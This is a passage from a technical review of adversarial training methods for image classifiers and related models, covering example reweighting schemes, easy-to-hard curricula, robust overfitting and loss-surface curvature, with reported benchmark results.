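The collapse in the second row follows almost directly from the definition of boundary examples. Early in training, PGD fools the network on almost every image the network classifies correctly, so leaving boundary examples unattacked is close to ordinary training. More surprisingly, the third row shows no benefit from attacking images that the network already got wrong, which supports the version of Friendly Adversarial Training that leaves such images unperturbed.

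Hua and colleagues save computation by giving the most PGD steps to boundary examples, which they define as the images that the network classifies correctly but with the least decisive probabilities. Robust examples get fewer steps and outliers the fewest. This made TRADES 2.2 times as fast on CIFAR-10 without lowering clean or robust accuracy.

### Counting the steps to a mistake

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues' method, GAIRAT, measures an image's distance from the boundary by κ, the number of PGD steps it takes to make the network misclassify the image. PGD still runs for all K steps and the network trains on the final result, but the loss on that result gets the weight

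w = ½ · (1 + tanh(λ + 5 · (1 − 2κ/K)))

The algorithm divides each weight by the total for the batch. A very large λ makes all the weights equal, which restores plain adversarial training. With K = 10 and λ = 0, the formula works almost like a switch:

| κ | 0 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.881 | 0.500 | 0.119 | 0.002 | 0.00005 |

An image that the network misclassifies without any attack has κ = 0 and gets full weight, whether it lies just across the boundary or is mislabeled. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues mention the option of discarding misclassified images far from the boundary, but don't use it.

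GAIRAT did very well under PGD and badly under AutoAttack. *Improving Adversarial Robustness by Putting More Regularizations on Less Robust Samples*, by Yang, Kong and Kim, compared it with plain adversarial training at 8/255. Each cell gives the percentage robust accuracy under 20-step PGD, followed by that under AutoAttack. Fashion-MNIST is a dataset of small pictures of clothing.

| Dataset | Plain | GAIRAT |
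|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 57.50 / 53.98 | 67.27 / 46.41 |
| CIFAR-100 | 32.27 / 28.66 | 30.55 / 24.19 |
| SVHN | 59.05 / 47.66 | 70.29 / 38.26 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 87.43 / 87.19 | 87.25 / 85.00 |

On CIFAR-10, GAIRAT's lead of almost ten points became a deficit of more than seven. Results from the individual attacks in AutoAttack suggest gradient masking. GAIRAT's accuracy was 63.14% under the cross-entropy version of PGD but 46.48% under the margin version, and Square Attack, which uses no gradients, reduced it to 55.19%. The 2021 re-evaluation of GAIRAT had already found gradient masking.

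Two other papers also report lower robust accuracy for GAIRAT than for plain training. Hou, Han and Li (2023), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness with Self-Paced Hard-Class Pair Reweighting*, measured 35.90% for GAIRAT and 46.90% for plain training under AutoAttack on a ResNet-18. Li and Spratling (2025), in *Robust shortcut and disordered robustness*, list 40.30% for GAIRAT and 53.42% for plain training on a WideResNet. With 500,000 extra images, they list 59.64% for GAIRAT and 59.53% for its baseline, so the weighting made little difference when there was enough data.

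The weights may explain part of the failure. If PGD needs nine steps to fool the network, the image is still vulnerable, but its weight is only about 0.0003. Training therefore almost ignores images on which PGD is slow, and a better attack can exploit them. This fault is specific to the formula, so other ways of emphasising images near the decision boundary could still work.

### Weighting by the probability of the true class

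Misclassification-aware adversarial training (MART), which Wang, Zou and colleagues proposed in 2020, uses the network's probabilities instead of counting steps. Let p be the class probabilities for the unaltered image, q those for the attacked copy, and y the true class. The loss is

−log q_y − log(1 − q_max) + λ · KL(p‖q) · (1 − p_y)

where q_max is the highest probability of any wrong class. The first two terms teach the network to label the attacked copy correctly and to doubt its strongest rival class. KL(p‖q) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities agree and grows as they move apart. TRADES applies this penalty to all images equally. MART multiplies it by 1 − p_y, so the penalty counts most for images that the network gets wrong before any attack.

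Yang and colleagues instead multiply the penalty by the probability of error on the attacked copy:

label-smoothed loss on the unaltered image + 2λ · KL(p‖q) · (1 − q_y)

Yang and colleagues derive this from a bound on the robust error, which consists of images that the network already gets wrong and images that it gets right until an attack changes its answer. In the second group, the true class is no longer the most probable on the attacked copy, so its probability q_y is at most ½ and 2(1 − q_y) is at least 1. The factor 2(1 − q_y) can therefore replace the condition that the attacked answer is wrong without lowering the bound. They acknowledge that the final loss is no longer a bound, because KL(p‖q) can be smaller than 1 even when the answer changes.

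They also derive a second bound, which leads to the weight p_y. This weight favours images that the network classifies correctly with confidence, the opposite of MART. The proof assumes that a correct answer always has a probability above ½, which is false with more than two classes. Replacing the factor 2 in the bound with the number of classes fixes the proof.

Opposite weightings can have similar effects because the penalty is largest when an attack changes the prediction. The table shows this with three made-up images in a two-class problem. The attack lowers the true class's probability from 95% to 85% for the robust image, from 80% to 20% for the boundary example and from 10% to 2% for the outlier. Each cell shows an image's share of the total penalty.

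| Weight on the penalty | Robust | Boundary | Outlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal (TRADES) | 5% | 86% | 9% |
| 1 − p_y (MART) | 1% | 68% | 31% |
| 1 − q_y | 1% | 88% | 11% |
| p_y | 7% | 92% | 1% |

The boundary example receives the largest share of the penalty in every row, and the rows differ mainly in how much falls on the outlier. MART puts a far larger share there than the other methods do, although the model's prediction on the outlier, which the penalty preserves, is already wrong.

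Yang and colleagues report these accuracies for a WideResNet-34-10 on CIFAR-10, averaged over three runs:

| Training | Clean | 20-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 87.02% | 57.50% | 53.98% |
| TRADES | 85.86% | 56.79% | 54.31% |
| MART | 83.17% | 57.84% | 51.84% |
| Weight 1 − q_y | 87.65% | 58.38% | 55.15% |

MART was slightly more accurate than plain training under PGD but two points less accurate under AutoAttack. Its accuracy was 56.30% under the cross-entropy version of PGD but 51.87% under the margin version, so it probably has some masking too. The version with weight p_y had 88.53% clean accuracy and 54.79% under the margin attack, almost as high as the 55.17% for 1 − q_y. This fits the idea that MART puts too much of its penalty on outliers, but MART also uses a different loss on the labels, which may explain some of the gap. On CIFAR-100, SVHN and Fashion-MNIST,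 however, MART's accuracy under AutoAttack was 0.7 to 2.3 points higher than that of plain training.

The weight 1 − q_y improved plain training by just over a point and TRADES by 0.8 points. When neither method used label smoothing, the gain on TRADES was 0.7 points, so smoothing contributed a little. The gains are small, but they hold under AutoAttack and exceed the reported variation between runs.

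To see where the gain came from, the team grouped the test images by the probability that a plainly trained network gave the true class under attack. Their network withstood 10-step PGD on 166 more of the 10,000 images than TRADES did. Most of these (121) were of middling difficulty, with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, while 40 were below 0.3 and only 5 were above 0.7.

A penalty on vulnerable images can also be combined with weaker attacks. When Yang and colleagues added the friendly attack to their method and to TRADES on a ResNet-18, their method had 86.21% clean accuracy and 50.07% accuracy under AutoAttack, while TRADES had 82.96% and 49.83%.

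### Pairs of classes that are easily confused

Hou and colleagues look for difficulty in pairs of classes instead of single images. In their test, PGD turned more than 40% of dog photographs into "cat", although nothing in the attack specified a target. The reason lies in the gradient. If wⱼ holds the last layer's weights for class j, an attack on the cross-entropy loss tries to move an image's features in the direction

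Σⱼ pⱼ · (wⱼ − w_y)

Wrong classes that already have a high probability dominate this sum, so the attack pushes the example toward the most similar class. Hou and colleagues' formula omits w_y, but this doesn't affect the conclusion.

Their method scales features and weights so that a class's score depends only on the angle θ between them and a constant s. It then changes the scores in the loss as follows:

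true class: s · cos θ_y · (1 − cos θ_y + β)

wrong class: s · cos θⱼ · (cos θⱼ + β)

Suppose a cat photograph has cosines of 0.6 for "cat", 0.5 for "dog" and 0.1 for "lorry", with s = 5 and β = 0.2. An ordinary loss on these cosines pushes the "dog" cosine down about 7 times as hard as the "lorry" one. The new loss pushes it 12 to 15 times as hard, depending on whether the gradient also passes through the factors in brackets. If it does, the true class's score peaks at a cosine of 0.6 as a side effect, so training stops rewarding higher confidence, much as a soft label would.

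The method also adds the penalty Σⱼ (pⱼ · log(pⱼ/qⱼ))² to keep predictions consistent under attack. Hou and colleagues removed each part in turn, on a ResNet-18 and CIFAR-10:

| Class pairs reweighted | New penalty | Clean | 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 84.26% | 59.56% |
| No | Yes | 82.49% | 58.74% |
| Yes | No | 84.01% | 56.14% |
| No | No | 83.33% | 54.58% |

Reweighting the class pairs, the part of the method most directly about hard pairs, added 0.8 to 1.6 points of robust accuracy, while the new penalty added 3.4 to 4.2.

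In the main comparison, the full method beat plain training by 11.6 points under 20-step PGD, but by only 1.2 points under AutoAttack (48.09% against 46.90%). Its AutoAttack lead over MART (47.87%) was 0.2 points, which is within the variation that Hou and colleagues report. Oddly, plain training had higher accuracy under AutoAttack than under 100-step PGD (45.73%). If its AutoAttack figure is too high, the real gain is larger than 1.2 points.

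### Attacking only part of the training set

Reweighting changes several things at once, so it is difficult to tell what hard images contribute. Losch, Omran and colleagues (2024) used a cleaner design in *On Adversarial Training Without Perturbing All Examples*. They chose a subset of the training data in advance, ran PGD only on that subset, and trained on the rest without attacking it. They limited the straight-line distance of a perturbation, to 0.5 on CIFAR, so their accuracies aren't comparable with those at 8/255. They used AutoAttack to choose when to stop training and to test the final model.

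To rank difficulty, they trained an ordinary classifier and calculated the entropy of its probabilities for each image, −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, averaged over the epochs. Entropy is high when the classifier is uncertain. A mislabelled photograph that the classifier confidently gets wrong would therefore count as easy, whereas counting mistakes would rank it among the hardest.

In the first experiment, they attacked only one CIFAR-10 class during training. Attacking only cats, the hardest class, gave 37.8% robust accuracy on the other nine classes, while attacking only cars, one of the easiest, gave 17.1%. Training without attacks gave close to zero. Similarity between classes didn't explain the difference, because even on trucks, which resemble cars, attacking cats gave 53% and attacking cars only 35%.

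The advantage of hard classes shrank on more complex data. When the team attacked several CIFAR-10 classes, choosing the hardest first beat choosing at random until the subset reached eight classes. On CIFAR-100 and a 200-class subset of ImageNet, attacking hard classes still gave the unattacked classes the most robustness, but choosing classes at random gave about the same overall robust accuracy.

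Losch and colleagues then chose individual images to attack. Attacking half the training set gave almost the same robust accuracy as attacking all of it, even on the ImageNet subset. Choosing the hardest images first worked much better than choosing the easiest first. But random images did about as well as the hardest ones on all three datasets, even when the subset was a tenth of CIFAR. They infer that closeness to the boundary matters less than they had expected, and suggest that the variety of the attacked images matters more.

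This is good evidence that attacks on the easiest images are mostly wasted, but weak evidence for seeking out the hardest, since a random half of the data works as well. The network also learned its classes from all the unaltered images, which may be why attacking only hard ones worked here, while Liu and colleagues' network failed when trained only on hard images.

### Memorisation and vulnerable images

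If networks fit hard images by memorising them, as Liu et al. and Lee et al. argue, giving those images more weight should speed up memorisation. This risk is greatest for GAIRAT, which multiplies the loss on the label, so a mislabelled photograph keeps its full weight until the network has learned the wrong label. A consistency penalty is less risky because it compares the network's predictions before and after an attack. The network can keep this penalty low on a mislabelled photograph without learning the wrong label.

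Li and Spratling tested this second kind of emphasis. They define an image's vulnerability as the rise in loss that an attack causes. During ordinary adversarial training on CIFAR-10, the most vulnerable tenth of the images became more vulnerable and the least vulnerable tenth became less so. PGD could still fool the most robust saved copy of the network on about 20% of the training images within the budget. For another 14%, no perturbation in the direction of the attack changed the network's answer, even at about 30 times the budget. Li and Spratling attribute this disparity to training minimising the total loss, which can fall even if the loss on some images rises.

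One study trained an adversarially trained network for ten more epochs with a penalty on the most vulnerable tenth of each batch. The penalty was the squared difference between the scores before and after the attack. Robust accuracy under 50-step PGD was 55.95%, compared with 51.78% for plain adversarial training. A stronger penalty made vulnerability more even and increased robustness on test images, but it lowered clean accuracy.

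Their full method gives every image a penalty with the weight

wᵢ = 1 − rᵢ/m

where m is the batch size and rᵢ is the image's rank, starting from 0 for the most vulnerable. It also perturbs the network's weights during training. On a WideResNet-34-10, accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 53.42% to 56.54%, with clean accuracy almost unchanged. Weight perturbation alone gave 54.04%, so it doesn't account for most of the gain. On CIFAR-100, the method gained three points of robust accuracy and lost three of clean accuracy. On TinyImageNet, it raised robust accuracy at the end of training by almost eight points and narrowed the gap to the best saved copy. Emphasising vulnerable images in this way therefore reduced robust overfitting, which is hard to square with the objection unless the objection concerns only the loss on the labels.

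Li and Spratling also report that Friendly Adversarial Training, which weakens attacks on vulnerable images, reached 47.48% robust accuracy under AutoAttack and 87.97% clean accuracy, compared with 53.42% and 85.90% for plain adversarial training. They took the figures for the friendly method from earlier publications with the same or very similar training settings, so small differences may not mean much, but a six-point loss in robust accuracy is large.

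Even so, Li and Spratling wait before emphasising vulnerable images. On CIFAR and TinyImageNet they add the penalty only at the first cut in the learning rate, because adding it earlier lowered both clean and robust accuracy. GAIRAT can likewise begin with equal weights for all images, since κ means little while the classifier is still poor.

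## Does an easy-to-hard order find a better solution or only change the speed?

Methods on both sides of this dispute depend on timing. Sitawarin and colleagues delay the full attack until late in training, while Li and Spratling delay their penalty on vulnerable images until the first cut in the learning rate. A sceptic would answer that a schedule can't achieve much by itself. If a run finishes with ordinary adversarial training on all the images, the weights that minimise its final loss are the same whatever came before, so the order changes only the path that training takes, as a high softmax temperature does.

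Once the attack in Smooth Adversarial Training reaches full strength, the curriculum affects the rest of training only through the current weights. How long that effect lasts depends on the shape of the loss. If a model has one weight θ and the loss (θ − 1)², each update of gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.1 shrinks the distance to the minimum by 20%. A curriculum that moves the starting point from 0 to 0.5 saves about three updates but doesn't change the end result. A neural network's loss has many minima, however, so a different starting point can lead to a different minimum, and then the benefit may last, as Bengio and colleagues hoped.

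Robust overfitting is a second reason to suspect that an easy-to-hard order only changes the speed. A curriculum that only slowed training would overfit less by the last epoch, so it would look better than standard training there without improving on early stopping.

### Ordering images in ordinary training

In *When Do Curricula Work?*, Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur (2020) trained more than 25,000 networks, all without adversarial attacks, to separate the effect of order from everything else a curriculum changes. They ranked each image by how often networks that had not trained on it labeled it correctly. A pacing function set how many images were available at each point in training. For example, it might start with 20% of the images and add more at a steady rate until all of them are available at epoch 40 of 100. They tried 180 pacing functions, each with the easiest images first, the hardest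 first and a random order.

In the random-order control, the training set grows at the same pace, but images join it regardless of difficulty. If easiest-first beats ordinary training but not the random order, the gain comes from the growing training set rather than the ordering.

Wu and colleagues also corrected for the luck involved in picking the best of 180 schedules. They trained 540 networks in the ordinary way, averaged their accuracies in groups of three, and used the best of the 180 averages as a baseline. If the accuracy of single runs has a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points, the average of three runs has a standard deviation of 0.17, and the best of 180 such averages will typically be almost half a point above the true mean, even if all 180 schedules are equally good.

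In 100-epoch runs of a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, many schedules beat the average ordinary run, but none beat the stricter baseline by a statistically significant margin. The three orders did about equally well, and a random order had the best average on CIFAR-10.

An easy-to-hard curriculum may make little difference because networks already learn mostly in that order. For each image, Wu and colleagues recorded the epoch from which a network classified it correctly for the rest of training. Common types of image network learned the images in a similar order, even with different training methods. Presenting easy images first left this order largely unchanged, but presenting hard images first made the network learn those sooner.

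Easiest-first order did help when training was very short. It beat ordinary training with five epochs, and by a larger margin with one. Hardest-first didn't help in either case. With one epoch, random order also beat ordinary training, so part of the benefit there came from growing the training set. With 50 epochs the advantage disappeared, as we would expect if the curriculum only sped up learning.

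Curricula also helped when many labels were wrong. When between 20% and 80% of the CIFAR-100 training images had random labels, easiest-first won by a wide margin at every level. But at 20% and 60%, the best schedules never used the mislabelled images. This was possible because some pacing functions would have reached the full training set only after training ended. The result therefore supports leaving harmful images out, but provides little evidence about delaying them. Both exceptions also held on larger photographs of food.

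These experiments measured clean accuracy, so they don't show how curricula affect accuracy under attack. Wu and colleagues think curricula help with short training and noisy labels because more of the images are then hard for the network. Attacked images are also harder to fit than unaltered ones, so curricula might be more useful in adversarial training than in ordinary training. The experiments also used rankings fixed in advance, so they don't cover methods such as Friendly Adversarial Training, which adjusts each attack to the current network.

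Sitawarin and colleagues' results fit this pattern. Their curricula made little difference to robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, where plain adversarial training works reasonably well. They helped most on Imagenette at 16/255 and on MNIST at 0.45, where plain training works badly or not at all. On MNIST the curricula did more than speed up training, because more epochs would be unlikely to fix the collapsed network that plain training produced.

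### Published curricula against plain training

A fair test of a curriculum in adversarial training needs five things:

- Equal computing time. Weak attacks often take fewer PGD steps, which can make a curriculum cheaper, while measuring curvature adds to the cost.
- Results for both the best and the last checkpoint, because of robust overfitting.
- A baseline with as much tuning as the curriculum. Someone who tries 20 schedules and reports the best should also try 20 versions of plain training.
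- Several runs with different random seeds, because many of the reported gains are about one point.
- AutoAttack, since some curricula owe their results under PGD to gradient masking.

The table shows the difference, in percentage points, between each published method and plain adversarial training on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Sitawarin and colleagues ran the comparisons in the first four rows on a WideResNet with early stopping. Cheng and colleagues proposed one of these methods, Customized Adversarial Training, in 2020. It gives each image its own perturbation budget and softens its label.

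| Method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic | +0.5 | −4.3 | AutoAttack |
| Customized | +3.4 | −14.9 | AutoAttack |
| Smooth, probability gap | +0.7 | +1.0 | AutoAttack |
| Smooth, curvature | −0.6 | −2.5 | AutoAttack |
| Friendly | +2.1 | −5.9 | AutoAttack, with figures from different papers |
| Growing budget, one ResNet-18 | +0.1 | +1.6 | Three of AutoAttack's four parts |

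Only two of the six methods gained robust accuracy, and both gains are uncertain. The probability version of Smooth Adversarial Training gained a point on the WideResNet but lost 0.6 points on a smaller ResNet. The growing budget seems to have been compared with the last checkpoint of a constant-budget network rather than its best. That network, trained by Liu and colleagues, had 42.7% robust accuracy. In experiments by Wu, Wang and Chen, the same type of network, also trained with PGD at 8/255, reached 48.81% under AutoAttack at its best checkpoint and 43.19% at its last. If Liu and colleagues did use the last checkpoint, early stopping could have gained more than three times as much as the growing budget did.

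The choice of attack matters when measuring robustness. On MNIST with a perturbation budget of 0.3, Customized Adversarial Training had 99.46% clean accuracy but 0% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 85.47% robust accuracy for plain adversarial training. Sitawarin and colleagues found that the method masks gradients, which makes PGD attacks less effective, and they think its label smoothing is the likely cause.

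In their experiments, plain training with early stopping did about as well as TRADES and often beat the earlier curricula. This supports the sceptical view on CIFAR-10, although the comparison can't rule out a real gain of about a point from the curricula.

### When the hard images come last

The methods in the table delay or weaken attacks. Delaying the hard images themselves raises a further problem, because those images seem to harm robustness late in training. Lee and colleagues tracked accuracy under attack during 200 epochs of PGD training on CIFAR-10. At epoch 100, when they first cut the learning rate, accuracy on the 10,000 hardest training images started to climb and accuracy on test images started to fall. Accuracy on the easiest training images hardly changed. The changes were larger with larger attack budgets. A curriculum that leaves the hard images until the end would introduce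 them just as the network becomes able to memorise them.

The main results of Lee and colleagues do not support an easy-to-hard curriculum, because the team removed or softened the hard images only for the last 20 epochs.

One of their smaller experiments is more direct. They trained a network on 20,000 images, half of them the hardest in CIFAR-10 and half chosen at random, until the first cut in the learning rate. They then continued in three ways:

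| Images after the cut | Robust accuracy on test images |
|---|---|
| All 20,000 | Fell |
| Only the random 10,000 | Rose |
| Only the hardest 10,000 | Fell |

Training only on the hardest images at the end is an extreme version of hard-last training, and the network may have lost accuracy partly because it forgot the easier ones. But forgetting can't explain the fall in the run that kept all 20,000 images. The rise in the middle row is surprising because that run continued with half as much data, which would normally make overfitting worse.

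By contrast, training on hard images early seems to do little lasting harm, since softening their labels from the first epoch worked no better than waiting until epoch 90. Liu, Huang and colleagues' results suggest that hard images may even be useful early on, because adding them to an early-stopped run produced gains.

Removing hard images from the start of training can also help. When Lee and colleagues left out the 5,000 hardest this way, robust accuracy rose by 2.7 points with PGD and 2.1 with TRADES. These gains are at the last checkpoint, while the gains from removing images after epoch 90 are at the best checkpoint, so we can't tell from these figures which time is better.

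These experiments compare networks that train on the hard images throughout, only early, or never. None tests a true easy-to-hard curriculum, in which a network trains on them only late. The timing of the damage suggests that memorisation would return once the hard images were added. Stopping soon afterwards might avoid this, but much of the benefit would then come from early stopping. A direct test would train four networks for the same number of updates, with hard images throughout, only early, only late, or never, and report the best and last checkpoints of each.

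Curricula that end on strong attacks may also overfit, because memorisation increases with the attack budget. Sitawarin and colleagues measured the gap between robust accuracy on training and test images over the last 20 epochs on CIFAR-10, when their schedules should have reached the full attack. The gap was 2.42 points for plain training, 2.33 for the probability version and 2.08 for the curvature version, each with an uncertainty of about 0.2. Starting with weak attacks therefore didn't clearly reduce overfitting in the probability version, and reduced it at most slightly in the curvature version. But the gap was small even in plain training, so there wasn't much overfitting to prevent.

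The timing argument applies to hard images added late in training with their full labels. Li and Spratling's success with a late emphasis on vulnerable images doesn't contradict it, because their penalty doesn't reward the network for memorising a label.

### Speed and final performance in driving policies

*From Attacks to Curricula* (Mei, Nie and colleagues, 2026) reports training speed and final performance separately for a different kind of adversarial training. The model is a driving policy, a network that controls a simulated car's steering and acceleration, and the attack changes another vehicle's path to provoke a crash. The policy learns by trial and error from rewards in traffic scenes reconstructed from real recordings, 382 for training and 98 for testing.

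An attacked traffic scene may leave the car no way to avoid a crash, whereas an attacked photograph normally still has a correct label. A policy can learn little from such a traffic scene, except perhaps to drive too cautiously everywhere. Mei and colleagues therefore tuned the attack to favour scenes that a rule-based expert driver could survive. This reduced the unsolvable scenes in their check from 606, about 4% of the total, to 20. The remaining scenes were about as dangerous as before, judged by how close in time the vehicles came to colliding.

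A second network predicts the probability p that the current policy will get through each scene. The training algorithm picks scenes in proportion to 1 − p, so a scene with a predicted success rate of 20% comes up four times as often as one with 80%. This favours hard scenes from the start, although the set of hard scenes changes as the policy improves. Another part of the method does go from easy to hard, because the chance of adding a new attack to a scene rises from zero to 90% over the first half of training.

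The table gives crash rates at the end of training and the number of simulation steps before the crash rate in normal traffic fell below 16%.

| Attacks | Choice of scenes | Crashes, normal traffic | Crashes, under attack | Steps to reach 16% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | Random | 15.95% | 35.77% | 950,002 |
| Solvable | Random | 14.79% | 33.27% | 692,842 |
| Solvable | Fixed difficulty scores | 14.70% | 35.50% | 876,497 |
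| Solvable | Past results | 14.85% | 34.97% | 913,249 |
| Solvable | Predicted failures | 11.80% | 31.37% | 564,274 |

Compared with training on unfiltered attacks and randomly chosen scenes, the full method reached the threshold 1.68 times as fast and ended with a 26% lower crash rate in normal traffic. Filtering out unsolvable scenes accounts for two-thirds of the steps saved but little more than a quarter of the drop in crashes. Choosing scenes by predicted failure accounts for the rest of both, but its three-point gain in normal traffic is not much larger than the variation between runs, which was 2.6 points with random scenes and 1.8 with scenes chosen by predicted failure.

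Choosing scenes by fixed difficulty scores was slower than choosing them at random and left the final crash rate in normal traffic almost unchanged. Wu and colleagues similarly found that a ranking fixed in advance adds little.

Even here, speed and final performance are hard to separate. Every run ended after about a million steps, and the policy trained with unfiltered attacks crossed the threshold only shortly before that. It may still have been improving, so a longer run might have narrowed the gap. The step counts also leave out the preparation, which included running many saved policies through the simulator to train the network that predicts failures. With that included, the method may save less computing time than the 40.6% reduction in steps suggests.

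### Difficulty in a multimodal model

*Dynamic Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Multimodal Large Language Models* (Bao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains a model that answers questions about pictures. A second model, the attacker, edits the pictures to make it answer wrongly, for example by adding a distracting object. An automatic check rejects edits that change the objects the question is about too much. The two models take turns training for three rounds, so the question-answering model faces a better attacker each time.

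Within each round, the question-answering model tries each edited picture ten times and then trains only on those it got right between three and seven times. This discards both the easiest and the hardest pictures. Bao and colleagues compared this choice with three others on VStar, a test of fine visual detail, and HRBench-4K, which uses high-resolution images:

| Edited pictures used for training | VStar | HRBench-4K |
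|---|---|---|
| Right 3 to 7 times out of 10 | 77.31% | 72.00% |
| All | 76.47% | 70.75% |
| Easiest only | 76.47% | 71.00% |
| Hardest only | 73.11% | 69.88% |

Training on only the hardest pictures gave the worst results on both tests. The evidence that medium difficulty is best is weaker. Judging by the published percentages, VStar has 238 questions, and the model trained on medium pictures got two more right than the model trained on the easiest and ten more than the model trained on the hardest. Both tests also use pictures that the attacker hasn't edited, so they measure how well the model sees, which may differ from how well it resists a new attack.

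The comparison tests which pictures to use, but not their order. The three rounds do use increasingly strong attacks, and accuracy on VStar rose from 71.01% before training to 75.63%, 77.31% and 80.25% after each round. But each round also added more training and new pictures. Training on unedited pictures alone raised accuracy to 74.79% on VStar and 71.75% on HRBench-4K, compared with 72.38% on HRBench-4K after all three rounds. Training a second model on the final attacker's pictures from the start, for the same number of updates, could test whether the rising strength of the attacks matters.

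## Are the resulting models smoother, and does that make them more robust?

An easy-to-hard order might still be worthwhile if it led to a smoother model. Sitawarin and colleagues designed both of their curricula with this aim, expecting weak early attacks to steer training towards flat regions of the loss surface, where small changes to the weights hardly affect the loss. They also expected networks from these regions to do better on new images. They did find flatter surfaces, but they only measured how the loss changes with the weights. There is very little evidence on whether curricula make a network's outputs change more slowly with the input, or simplify its decision boundary.

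### Why a larger budget makes the loss surface rougher

The theory comes from the 2020 work on growing budgets by Liu and colleagues. They assume that the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights changes gradually, by at most A per unit of change in the weights and at most B per unit of change in the image. For any two sets of weights θ₁ and θ₂, they then prove that

‖∇L(θ₁) − ∇L(θ₂)‖ ≤ A · ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖ + 2εB

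where L is the loss under the worst attack within the budget ε. Without an attack the last term is zero, so nearly identical weights have nearly identical gradients. With an attack, that term remains however close the two sets of weights are, so the gradient can jump.

Moving from θ₁ to θ₂ with the attacked image held fixed changes the gradient by at most A · ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖. But θ₁ and θ₂ may have different worst images. Both images lie within ε of the original, so they are at most 2ε apart, and swapping one for the other changes the gradient by at most 2εB.

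Their example with one weight θ, the input x = 1 and the loss log(1 + exp(θx)) has such a jump at θ = 0. The worst input is 1 − ε when θ is just below zero and 1 + ε when θ is just above it. The slope of the loss at θ = 0 is half the input, so it jumps by ε. It goes from 0.2 to 0.8 when the budget ε is 0.6, and from −0.1 to 1.1 when ε is 1.2.

The theorem gives an upper bound on roughness, and a particular network may be well below it. Sitawarin and colleagues call the bound loose and hard to compute. The theorem's assumptions also exclude ReLU, the most common activation function, because it has a kink at zero, though Liu and colleagues argue that the conclusion still holds for ReLU networks. *Smoothness Analysis of Adversarial Training* (2021) also proves that the smoothness of the adversarial loss depends on the limits placed on the attack, and reports that EntropySGD, an optimiser that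 favours wide valleys in the loss, makes the adversarial loss smoother.

The "smooth" in *Smooth Adversarial Training* (2020) refers to the activation functions it uses in place of ReLU, and the paper does not study curricula. It reports gains of 9.5 points in accuracy and 11.6 in robustness over the previous best on ImageNet.

For a curriculum, the theorem promises a smoother surface only while the attack is weaker than in plain adversarial training.

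### Measuring curvature with the Hessian

At a minimum of the loss, the slope is zero in every direction, but as the weights move away, it grows faster in some directions than in others. The largest eigenvalue of the Hessian is the rate in the direction where the slope grows fastest. If it is 50, moving the weights by 0.1 in that direction raises the loss by about ½ × 50 × 0.1² = 0.25, compared with 0.025 if it is 5.

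The power method can estimate the greatest curvature without computing the full Hessian. It starts with a random direction, measures how the gradient changes along it, and uses that change as the next direction. After a few repetitions, it usually settles on the direction of greatest curvature.

Liu and colleagues estimated the top 20 eigenvalues for ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10 with constant budgets of 0, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. The eigenvalues rose with the budget, even after a correction for the overall scale of the loss. They also shifted each network's weights in opposite directions and compared the attacks that PGD found at the two points. The attacks were nearly the same along a random direction, and the robust error didn't change. They differed much more along the direction of greatest curvature, where the error rose sharply. This fits the theorem's account that sudden changes in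 the worst-case image cause the roughness.

*Adversarial Training Makes Weight Loss Landscape Sharper in Logistic Regression* (2021) found that random noise on the inputs sharpened the loss surface much less than adversarial noise did. Part of the reason may be that an attack is designed to lower p, the predicted probability of the true class. The curvature of the logistic loss with respect to the score is p(1 − p), which is 0.01 at p = 0.99 but 0.16 at p = 0.8. Curvature therefore depends partly on how confident the network is, which complicates any comparison between training methods.

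### What the curricula changed

Sitawarin and colleagues computed the largest Hessian eigenvalue after every epoch of training on CIFAR-10, using PGD examples made from the same random sample of training images. They also tracked the sum of all the eigenvalues and the size of the gradient. All three measures were erratic until epoch 40, when the team cut the learning rate from 0.05 to 0.005. After that, models trained with either curriculum had lower curvature than those from plain adversarial training, and the probability version had the lowest. The paper plots these results but doesn't list the values, so the size of the difference is hard to state.

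Part of the early difference could come from weaker attacks, since some schedules reach full attack strength only at epoch 80. A difference that remains at the end of training is better evidence that the curricula led to a different solution.

The version that controls curvature directly did not produce the flattest network. To save time, it approximates curvature, and the approximate ranking of images had a correlation of only 0.61 to 0.65 with the exact ranking. The probability version doesn't measure curvature. Its network had higher clean accuracy than the plain one, and its lower curvature may be partly because it was more confident on the training images.

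Sitawarin and colleagues also hold the attacked image fixed while they vary the weights, which they acknowledge only approximates the true Hessian. This omits the source of the extra roughness in Liu and colleagues' theorem, where the attacked image changes with the weights. *How Learning Dynamics Drive Adversarially Robust Generalization?* (2024) derives a further curvature term that involves both the weights and the input and is never negative. The fixed-image measurement therefore probably understates the curvature, perhaps by different amounts for different methods.

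Sitawarin and colleagues also plot the loss along two random directions, and the surfaces from the curricula look smoother. These plots are weaker evidence than the eigenvalues because a surface can look flat along a random direction and still be steep along another, as Liu and colleagues' test with shifted weights shows.

### Smooth outputs and small input gradients

Robustness depends more directly on how quickly the outputs change with the input. Suppose that changing every colour value by up to the budget ε lowers an image's margin by at most L · ε. The image is then safe if its margin exceeds L · ε. On a colour scale from 0 to 1, a budget of 8/255 is about 0.031. If L is 50, the margin can fall by at most 1.6, so an image with a margin of 3 is safe. If L is 200, the margin could fall by up to 6.3, so the same image is not guaranteed to be safe. Multiplying all the scores by 10 multiplies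 both L and the margin by 10, so only their ratio matters.

Sitawarin et al. and Liu et al. compared their curricula on accuracy and on the loss surface in the weights, so this ratio is unknown. The closest evidence comes from Liu, Huang et al., whose Lipschitz bounds were much lower after training on easy images than on hard ones. But those are upper bounds, and they come from different training sets, not different training orders.

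The gradient of the loss with respect to the image is easier to compute, but a small gradient doesn't by itself show that a network is robust. A network that gives every image the same output has a gradient of zero, and a high temperature or rounding can mask the gradient, making it smaller without making the network more robust. The gradient also measures only how the loss changes very close to the image, so the output can still change sharply elsewhere within the perturbation budget.

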